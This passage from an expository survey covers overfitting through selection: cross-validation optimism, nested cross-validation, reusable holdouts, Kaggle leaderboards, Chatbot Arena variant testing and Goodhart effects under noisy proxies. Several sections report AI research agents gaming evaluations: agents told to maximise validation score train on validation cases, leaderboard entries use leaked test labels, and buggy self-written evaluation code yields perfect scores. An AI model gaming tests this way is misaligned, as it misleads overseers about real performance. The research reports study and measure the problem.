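| waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 / 56.4 | 9.8% / 11.8% |
| splice | 1,000 | 60 | 186.8 / 130.9 | 10.8% / 9.9% |
| image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 / 44.5 | 3.0% / 2.2% |

On the heart data, the flexible kernel has 14 hyperparameters and 170 cases to tune them on. An analyst who chose between the kernels by their selection scores would pick the flexible one and misclassify about six more cases in every hundred than with the other kernel. This is a selection loss as well as an optimism gap. The flexible kernel did best on the splice and image data, which have the largest training sets.

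On the twonorm benchmark, the flexible kernel had a worse selection score than the simple kernel as well as a worse test error. Its lowest possible selection score can't be higher than the simple kernel's, so the search must have stopped short of the minimum, and this bad result didn't come from over-fitting the score.

Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, which they tuned by maximising the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability of the observed data under the model. This involves no cross-validation, but the pattern was similar. On the heart data, the flexible version had higher evidence than the simple version but also a higher test error, 19.8% compared with 16.7%.

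### How common turnover is

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for turnover in the validation and test results of seven large tuning studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved test performance at any point. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no turnover, and in about 10% the final choice did worse on the test data than the first setting tried.

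These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. To measure turnover, Schneider and colleagues compared the final choice with whichever earlier leader had the best test score. Test scores are noisy too, so picking the best one introduces a small winner's curse.

In one of the seven studies, the original researchers had varied the validation method and the amount of data. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced the odds of turnover by about 38% compared with a single validation split, and using 5,000 cases instead of 500 reduced them by about 47%. Early stopping, which Cawley and Talbot had listed as a possible remedy, helped only a little, perhaps partly because it sometimes ends the search before reaching a better setting.

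The same study included runs that drew a new validation split for every setting. For single splits scored by ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, this increased the optimism gap by about 0.055 but reduced the selection loss by about 0.006. These runs therefore selected better settings, although the winning scores were less trustworthy. A larger gap is expected when candidates no longer share the same validation cases.

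### Two shortcuts that flatter the result

Analysts who tune a model once and then report its performance can easily leave the effect of tuning out of the estimate. Cawley and Talbot compared two common shortcuts with a fair protocol that retunes the model on every training set.

One shortcut is to tune the hyperparameters on all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study, and then cross-validate with those values fixed. Every test case has then influenced the tuning. With the simple kernel, which has only two hyperparameters, the shortcut gave an optimistic error rate on all 13 benchmarks. The typical gap from the fair protocol was about 0.2 percentage points. The largest was 1.19, on the breast cancer data, where the shortcut gave 26.3% and the fair protocol 27.5%. For comparison, three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tested fairly on the same benchmark had error rates within about 0.2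 points of one another.

The other shortcut came from the paper that popularised the benchmarks. Researchers tuned on the first five training sets only, took the median of each hyperparameter, and used those medians for all 100. On the heart data this reduced the apparent error from 16.7% to 15.7%. The three classifiers performed almost identically under the fair protocol. When Cawley and Talbot applied the median shortcut to only one of them, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two.

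The apparent error was too low partly because some of the test cases had been in those first five training sets. But it was still too low when Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between training and test sets. The median of five tuned values varies less than one tuned value, so it is usually closer to the best setting. Without overlap, the test data give an unbiased estimate of the error of a model with the median setting. But a user with a single data set would have to tune on that alone, and would on average get a worse model.

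The median shortcut can also hide a bad tuning method. Cawley and Talbot tuned one classifier with a very noisy selection score, and it ranked poorly under the fair protocol. The method looked competitive under the median shortcut because taking the median removed much of the noise.

### Tuning on pure noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the optimism gap on data with no signal. They simulated at least 1,000 gene-expression studies, each with 40 samples split evenly between two classes and 6,000 randomly generated features. Any classifier's true error on such data is 50%.

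Varma and Simon first tried *shrunken centroids*, which pulls the average profiles of the two classes towards each other and then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. A single hyperparameter controls how far to pull them, and they chose the value with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. That error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets. On 20,000 new samples the tuned classifier was wrong half the time, because the data contained no real difference between the classes.

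They also tuned a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between the classes, over a grid of two hyperparameters. Its lowest leave-one-out error averaged 41.7% and was below 30% on 22.2% of the data sets. (The abstract says 38%, which doesn't match the results table.)

Tuning one hyperparameter was therefore enough to produce a gap of 12 percentage points. With 40 samples and a true error of 50%, the estimated error rate has a standard deviation of about 8 points, even if the individual mistakes are independent. Picking the best of ten unrelated candidates would produce a gap of about 12 points on average.

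### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and repeat it every time the data change. *Nested cross-validation* does this with one cross-validation inside another. With five folds at each level and 100 settings to try, it works as follows:

1. Split the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Split the other four fifths into five inner folds. Use ordinary cross-validation on them to score all 100 settings, and pick the best.
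3. Fit a model with that setting to the whole four fifths, and score it on the outer fold that was set aside.
4. Do the same with each of the other outer folds set aside in turn, choosing the setting afresh each time.
5. Average the five outer scores.

Nested cross-validation tests each chosen setting on an outer fold that was not used to choose it. This takes 2,505 model fits, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation of the same settings.

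The five rounds may choose five different settings, so the average doesn't describe any one of them. It estimates how well the procedure of tuning and fitting performs on data sets slightly smaller than the full one. To get a model to use, the analyst runs the procedure once more on all the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that this final refit "does not create a new performance estimate". According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to separate cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing one.

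Even without any selection, a cross-validation score describes the fitting procedure more than the fitted model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for least-squares regression with normal errors of constant size. Once the predictor values are given, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. An unusually good estimate is therefore no sign of an unusually good fit. (Bates and colleagues also propose a "nested cross-validation", but theirs is a different scheme for calculating confidence intervals.)

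Fox and Monette (2026) show what nesting corrects with a simulated example in *Cross-validating model selection*. They generated 1,000 observations of an outcome with variance 1, along with 100 predictors unrelated to it. Forward selection kept 15 of the predictors. Cross-validating the selected model gave a mean squared error of 0.96, lower than any model's true error could be. Cross-validating the whole selection procedure gave 1.07. The printed coefficients imply that the selected model's true error is about 1.05. Forward selection chose quite different sets of predictors across the ten folds, and only three predictors appeared in all ten sets.

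Nested estimates tend to be slightly pessimistic. On data with ten informative features, Varma and Simon's nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. On pure noise, their nested estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2% instead of 50%. Varma and Simon attribute both differences to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the result on pure noise, where the true error is 50% for any training size. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from two equal classes leaves 19 training samples from its class and 20 from the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

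### Is nesting necessary?

Wainer and Cawley later argued, in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018), that nesting is often unnecessary for choosing a classifier. They compared it with "flat" cross-validation, which uses one set of scores both to tune each algorithm and to choose among the tuned algorithms. For any given algorithm, the two methods lead to the same final hyperparameters, so nesting can change only which algorithm the analyst picks.

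One study tested 12 algorithms on 115 real two-class data sets. The researchers split each data set in half six times, chose an algorithm using one half, and measured its accuracy on the other. Flat and nested cross-validation chose the same algorithm 71% of the time when selecting among the three strongest, and 62% of the time when selecting among all 12, compared with 8% for random choices among the 12. On data sets with at least 2,000 cases, agreement rose to 80% for the three strongest algorithms and 71% for all 12.

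When the choices differed, the chosen algorithms usually had similar accuracy. Wainer and Cawley called a difference irrelevant if it was smaller than the typical error in the nested estimate, and the average difference was 0.4 percentage points below that threshold. This is good evidence that practitioners will seldom lose much accuracy by skipping the nesting, although it doesn't show that they lose none.

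The result concerns selection loss. Wainer and Cawley agree that the flat score overestimates future accuracy, but if tuning inflates every algorithm's score by about the same amount, the best algorithm still scores highest. That condition is plausible for their algorithms, which had one to three hyperparameters each. Wainer and Cawley are less confident when algorithms differ greatly in their number of hyperparameters, and give the flexible kernel as an example.

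Even in Wainer and Cawley's own data, the bias wasn't equal across algorithms. Gradient boosting, which had one more hyperparameter than the two algorithms closest to it in rank, had the best average rank under flat cross-validation but came third under nested cross-validation. Random forests moved from third to first. Wainer and Cawley therefore don't recommend flat cross-validation to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another.

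The optimism gap can also be negligible. In scikit-learn's *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation*, an example on a small flower-classification data set, the flat score was only 0.008 higher on average. Fox and Monette give a case in which every fold selected the same five predictors, and both estimates of the error rate were 33.1%. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together during searches of up to 200 steps.

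In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned neural networks on the test data. They trained 36,000 models, trying 30 settings in each run. On two image benchmarks, tuning on the test set and tuning on a separate validation set led to equally accurate settings in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both led to the same setting. Tuning on the test set hardly changed the ranking of the models. It raised the reported accuracy, but usually by less than the standard deviation between runs. That comparison makes the bias look more harmless than it is, because averaging over many runs removes the noise but not the bias.

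Nested cross-validation is easier to justify when there are a huge number of candidates and the study's main purpose is to report performance. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) asked how well survey data on children up to age nine predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on a sample of 2,121 families, and used five outer and five inner folds to avoid the winner's curse.

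Nesting doesn't account for decisions that researchers make themselves after looking at the results. Cantrell and colleagues refined their data preparation and tuning ranges over several rounds, so they kept another 2,121 families out of the study entirely. They plan to run the finished procedure on those families once, after peer review. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, if the result on such reserved data leads researchers to change the model, the data have become part of development, and the changed model needs to be tested on new data.

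## Validation sets used many times: competitions, leaderboards and research agents

Few researchers reserve data for a single test, as Cantrell and colleagues did. More often, a whole field scores its models on the same public test sets for years and designs new models in response to the results. Researchers are then using the test sets to select models, so the scores can become too high, just as cross-validation scores do. How fast this happens depends on how many cases the test set has and how much people learn from it each time.

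### A list of candidates fixed in advance

Suppose each test case gives a result between 0 and 1, such as right or wrong, and a classifier's score is its average over $n$ cases. If nobody used those cases to choose the classifier, Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that the score is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true accuracy is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $K$ classifiers, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most $K$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound in their study of competition leaderboards. Setting it equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

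$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $K$ scores are within this margin of the true accuracies.

With 10,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and 3.0 points for a million. The number of classifiers has little effect because it enters the formula only through its logarithm. The number of test cases has a much larger effect, and with only 100 cases the margin is 14 points for one classifier and 25 points for 10,000 classifiers.

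The last figure is plausible. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

### Choices that depend on earlier scores

The bound requires the list of classifiers to be fixed before anyone sees a score. A participant who reads each score before designing the next classifier does not meet this requirement. Their fifth submission, for example, depends on the first four scores, which depend on the test cases.

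For the argument to hold, $K$ would have to be the number of classifiers the participant might have submitted after any sequence of scores. A test set of 10,000 cases allows 10,001 different accuracies, so after ten submissions there are about $10^{40}$ possible score histories, and each could lead to a different eleventh classifier. Putting $K = 10^{40}$ into the formula gives a margin of 6.9 points. After 1,000 submissions the margin is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

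A simple attack shows that the danger is real. Suppose the test set has two classes and 10,000 cases, and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best of them will score about 51.6%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. But the participant can do better by reversing every list that scored below 50% and then submitting the majority vote of all 1,000. Each list now beats chance by only about 0.4 points on these cases, but the vote adds up the small advantages. Its expected score is

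$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} ,$$

which is 60%. On new cases the vote is right half the time. The optimism gap of 10 points is more than four times the margin for a fixed list of the same length, even though only the last submission depended on any scores.

Blum and Hardt point out that the error of ordinary leaderboard scoring can grow like $\sqrt K$ when participants adapt. They also ran an attack designed to bias the scores as much as possible, and the scoring method used by Kaggle, a competition platform, quickly became inaccurate as submissions accumulated.

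### Telling participants less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, make a held-out set reusable by putting an algorithm between it and the analyst. The analyst works freely on the training data and submits models for checking. The algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it only confirms this, so the analyst learns a single bit. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction has the training average here, apparently by a slip, since the analyst can already compute that.)

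The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that barely depend on any one record. The number of models Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows no faster than the square of the number of cases. An analyst who seldom overfits can therefore reuse the held-out set many times.

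Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for competitions where participants submit only a list of predicted labels. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and the best error so far is 20%. A submission with an error of 19.5% gets 20% again. One with an error of 18.7% gets 19%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. In the voting attack, nearly all the random lists would get the same score, so the participant couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

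The proof again counts possible histories, but there are far fewer. With a margin of 1 point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The history is fixed by when those improvements came and how large they were. The Ladder's error is at most of order $(\ln(Kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and this bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$, even for a list of submissions fixed in advance.

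In a stricter version, the participant learns only whether each submission is a new best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate the margins for 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories, and the margin is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission.

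The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. A participant with several accounts can collect more information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed may grow in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

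Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. The resulting leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own, because the participants hadn't overfitted much.

### New images for old benchmarks

The best-known check on a heavily reused test set is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, for years to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, closely following the original procedures, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

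Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell on the new images because they were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been reused. If the drop were optimism from years of reuse, the models with the highest old scores should have dropped the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

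A simple model shows how harder images could produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier with skill $s$ classifies a share $\Phi(s-h)$ of images correctly, where $h$ is their average difficulty. If two classifiers have accuracies of 70% and 80% when $h = 0$, raising $h$ to 0.35 reduces these to about 57% and 69%. Both drops are between 11 and 14 points, the ranking is unchanged, and the lead grows from 10 points to 12.

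In this explanation, the old scores were fairly accurate for the old kind of image, and the models' true accuracy changed because the new photographs were slightly harder. A held-out set protects against luck in the sample, but even an unused one can't show how a model will do on a different kind of case. The retest doesn't rule out a small effect of reuse on top of the large effect of difficulty, but it does make it hard to believe that the progress on ImageNet was mostly overfitting.

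### Kaggle's private scores

Kaggle competitions provide a more direct comparison because they divide the test cases into two sets. During the competition, participants see their scores on one set on a public leaderboard. The final ranking uses the other, private set, which participants have not been able to tune their models to. If the division is random, the two sets should be similarly difficult, so a drop from public to private score is a sign of overfitting.

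Some participants do overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. By its own account, it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score, and its results had a sharp peak on the public cases that didn't appear on the private ones. (Even the private score of the winner is the highest of many, so it may be slightly too high. A bootstrap analysis found that first place was secure but that second and third could have been the other way round.)

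The Higgs team seems to have been an exception. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues' summary, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large average differences between public and private scores, but it selected them for having the largest differences.

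Participants do much less damage than the voting attack, partly because they submit models that they expect to work instead of trying to exploit the test set, and partly because Kaggle limits how often they can submit. Bertran and colleagues review several other explanations. Competing models tend to agree on most cases, so they share most of their errors, which shrinks the optimism gap as it did among correlated regression models. Tests with many classes are also harder to exploit, because a random guess is so rarely right that its score reveals little about the labels.

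Their own explanation is that successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the winning recipe often consists of a few familiar choices of architecture, optimiser and training schedule. A recipe that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the particular test cases.

They tested this on AI research agents, language models that write and run code to train other models. An agent searched for good models on each of eight tasks, using validation scores. A second agent then received only the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy, at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved its best score, the second agent's model came within 5% of that score or beat it. The validation scores stayed close to scores on held-out data that neither agent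 saw. One-bit feedback led to models at least as good as those found with full numerical scores.

To see whether the test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. The agents trained on the validation cases, and at 38 of 102 points the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Second agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and all but six of the other 64.

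The experiments support the explanation better than the formal bound does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, 32 tokens could in principle encode enough information to give a margin of about 20 points. Validation sets of 5,000 cases or more also left little sampling noise for an honest search to exploit.

### Research agents that search by validation score

Other experiments with research agents found a larger problem. They used *MLE-Bench*, a set of 75 tasks from past Kaggle competitions. An agent's result is usually its medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a medal in the original competition. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of these tasks for 24 hours each. Each agent writes solutions, estimates their performance by five-fold cross-validation, and modifies the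 more promising ones. At the end it submits the solution with the best validation score.

One agent's validation results kept improving for the whole 24 hours, but its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly, a mild case of turnover. Toledo and colleagues then let the agents look at the test scores, to measure what relying on validation had cost:

| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the final solution | Gain in medal rate, percentage points |
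|---|---|---|
| validation | validation | baseline |
| validation | test | 9 to 13 |
| test | test | 9.4 to 16.6 |

These are large gains for agents whose medal rates were mostly between 40% and 47%. Most of the loss came from the final choice, when the agents had already found better solutions but didn't select them. For the two agents with less greedy search methods, choosing the final solution by test score recovered the whole difference.

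The difference between choosing by validation score and choosing by test score estimates the selection loss. Like Schneider and colleagues' turnover figures, this estimate is probably too high because the best test score is partly luck. Choosing the solution on one half of the test data and counting medals on the other half would avoid this.

A follow-up paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), argues that the decline had less to do with repeated use of the validation data than with how the agents scored themselves. Each solution came with its own evaluation code and random data split. Some won because of a lucky split, and others because of bugs, including one that produced a perfect score on any data.

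Their new agent no longer scores its own work. Before the search begins, the system sets aside two fixed tenths of the labelled data and hides the labels. One tenth guides the search and the other picks the final solution. On 30 MLE-Bench tasks, they measured the average percentage of human competitors that the agent would have beaten:

| | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
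| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The text of the paper gives the improvements as 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these results imply.)

With the fixed evaluation, choosing by test score would have gained only about 4 more points. These are points of percentile rank, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 9 to 13, which are points of medal rate. The comparison between the two hidden tenths is more informative. It hardly mattered which one was used to pick the final solution, whereas the second should have picked noticeably better solutions if the search had overfitted the first. The agent also kept improving on the test data when the first tenth was used both to guide the search and to pick the final solution.

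Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the earlier problem as evaluation noise rather than overfitting, but picking solutions for their lucky splits is still the winner's curse. They show that a fixed set can remain reliable through 72 hours of search by eight parallel agents. The new procedure changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from removing lucky splits and how much from preventing bugs. The distinction matters because a bug is a systematic error. Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for every setting slightly improved the final choice, but their search couldn't rewrite the evaluation code.

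Test labels can also leak. By April 2026, the top two entries on the official MLE-Bench leaderboard, with medal rates of 78% and 63%, were marked for known leakage, meaning their developers had noted that the agent used leaked test labels. In one task about requests for free pizza, a data field reveals the outcome. The bounds above assume that information about the labels comes only through the scores, so they don't cover such cases.

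### Publishing the best of many private variants

Developers of language models can also select among variants before a score becomes public. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same formula that reward models use for preferences, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best one's rating. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

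Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.)

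LMArena's operators reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. They put the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expect it to disappear as new votes arrive. They note that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies' ratings overlap. They also dispute that private testing was secret or reserved for certain developers.

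A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. For evenly matched models, a rating based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt n$ points, if we ignore ties and treat the opponents' ratings as known. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by 2.25 standard errors on average, or about 14 points, and the best of 27 by about 13.

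The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the noise had a standard deviation of only about 6 points, most of the spread would be real, and the developer would have found a variant that voters do prefer. The optimism gap would be only about 3 of the 50 points. LMArena similarly defends private testing as a way for developers to identify their best models. But the leaderboard can still mislead readers who use it to compare developers, because a developer who publishes the best of 20 variants can outrank one whose models are better on average but who submitted only one.

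The overlap between the intervals doesn't resolve the objection about identical copies. Each rating is uncertain by about 21 points either way, so a difference of 17 points is ordinary noise, and a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise.

If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes act as a held-out set. But if the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias from selecting the best variant. Rating the released model on new votes alone would remove this bias immediately. The ten-variant threshold is also lenient, since the best of ten equally good variants with 2,000 votes each would be overrated by about 12 points and would not be marked as provisional.

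New votes remove only the error that comes from sampling noise. Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. If training on Arena data can also raise a model's rating on the Arena itself, new votes won't remove the gain, because voters will keep asking the kind of question the model was trained for.

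## A proxy equal to the truth plus independent noise

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error independent of that value. The error might come from luck in a test set or a permanent quirk of a reward model, but its source doesn't affect the choice. If the errors have the same spread, picking the best of 100 regression models is the same problem as picking the best of 100 answers from a language model.

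### The Gaussian case

Let $X$ be the true value of a randomly drawn candidate and $S = X + Z$ its score, where $Z$ is the error. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normal, both with mean zero. We want to find the expected true value of a candidate with score $s$.

Consider the difference $X - \beta S$ for some number $\beta$. Its covariance with the score is $\mathrm{Var}(X) - \beta\,(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$, which is zero when

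$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so with this $\beta$ the difference averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \beta s .$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for errors that aren't normally distributed, if they always stay close to their mean.

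When the truth and the noise have equal variances, $\beta$ is one half. In his blog post *How much do you believe your results* (2023), Eric Neyman imagines a government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions. True benefits and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An intervention that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2, because on average half of a high score comes from measurement error.

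The best of $K$ candidates has an average score of $m_K\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$, where $m_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals, and an average true value of $\beta$ times that. With both variances equal to 1:

| Candidates $K$ | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
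| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The optimism gap and the selection loss both grow with the number of candidates, but so does the winner's true value. That value never starts to fall, because $\beta$ is positive however noisy the scores are. Gao and colleagues conclude that this model alone can't explain their experiments, in which the true value eventually fell.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was to shrink each estimate towards a prior guess, and in the Gaussian case the right amount of shrinkage is the same $\beta$. If the analyst's prior for the true values is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, Bayes' rule gives an expected true value of

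$$\mu + \beta\,(s-\mu) .$$

If the prior is correct, the winner's shrunk score is right on average, however many candidates were compared, so it needs no further correction. This is because each shrunk score is the candidate's expected true value given all the scores, and the scores determine which candidate wins.

A wrong prior biases the estimates, and some errors are worse than others. Suppose the true values and the noise have equal variances. If the analyst sets the prior mean too high by 1, every estimate is too high by 0.5, however many candidates there are. If the analyst thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, the analyst multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the winner's curse returns, though it is smaller than with raw scores. The best of 100 candidates gets an estimate of 2.84, which is 1.06 too high, and the best of 1,000 gets one that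 is 1.38 too high.

### No worse than a random pick

If the errors are independent of true value and follow the same distribution for every candidate, the candidate with the highest proxy score is on average at least as good as one picked at random, even when the errors aren't normal.

Suppose candidate A has a higher true value than candidate B. If a set of errors makes B win, swapping A's error with B's makes A win, because A then scores at least as high as B did before, and B scores no higher than it did before. The swapped errors are as likely as the original ones, so A must win at least as often as B. Since better candidates win at least as often as worse ones, the winner's average true value can't be below the average of all the candidates.

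Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas prove a version of this in their post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, for a chooser who accepts any candidate with a score of at least $t$. A candidate with error $z$ passes if its true value is at least $t - z$. For every $z$, this condition can only raise the expected true value.

### Unequal noise

Selecting the candidate with the highest proxy score can do worse than selecting at random if some candidates have noisier scores than others. Take 50 good candidates with a true value of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 bad ones with a true value of 0 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every score is unbiased, but the highest score averages about 1.22 among the good candidates and about 2.25 among the bad ones. The top-scoring candidate is a bad one about 99.7% of the time, compared with half the time for a random pick.

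*Goodhart's Curse*, a web page about an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a harsher example. Five actions are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$2. Another five are worth −\$20 each, with a standard deviation of \$100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate means taking a bad one about nine times in ten.

An analyst who knows the noise levels can fix this by shrinking each score toward the mean by its own factor, $\beta$. In the example with 100 candidates, the true values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so $\beta$ is 0.96 for the precise scores and 0.2 for the noisy ones. The best precise score shrinks only from 1.22 to 1.20, but the best noisy one shrinks from 2.25 to 0.85, so a good candidate wins nearly every time. An analyst who assumed the same noise level for every candidate would shrink all the scores by the same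 factor. Their order would not change, so a candidate with a true value of zero would still win. More generally, according to the page, a search over many options tends to find any place where the prior or the assumed variances are badly wrong.

Often the analyst doesn't know which scores are noisier. In another of Neyman's scenarios, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, and the trials aren't labelled. Very high scores come mostly from the noisier trials, so a higher score can mean a lower expected benefit. The expected benefit reaches 0.64 at a score of about 2.6, falls to 0.52 at 4.5, and returns to 0.64 only at about 6.4.

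Neyman then lets the noise level vary continuously, with no upper limit. The expected benefit peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, then falls and does not recover, because an extremely high score is mainly a sign of an extremely noisy trial. The errors are still independent of the true benefits, and no intervention is known in advance to have a noisier trial than another. The guarantee that selection is no worse than chance therefore holds, but choosing from more trials can still make the winner worse.

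### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors like those in Neyman's last scenario are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(Z > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0 .$$

If errors are standard normal, fewer than 1% of those above 4 are also above 5. If they instead have a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$, about half of those above 4 are also above 5.

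A very high score requires a high true value, a large error, or some of both. When both are normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a moderately high true value plus a moderately large error. When the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score most likely comes from one very large error on an otherwise ordinary candidate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold $t$ tends to the population average as $t$ rises. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, although it is only as bad as not selecting at all. If the error's tail is instead light enough, as a normal error's is, and the true value has no upper limit, a high enough threshold can make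 the expected true value arbitrarily large.

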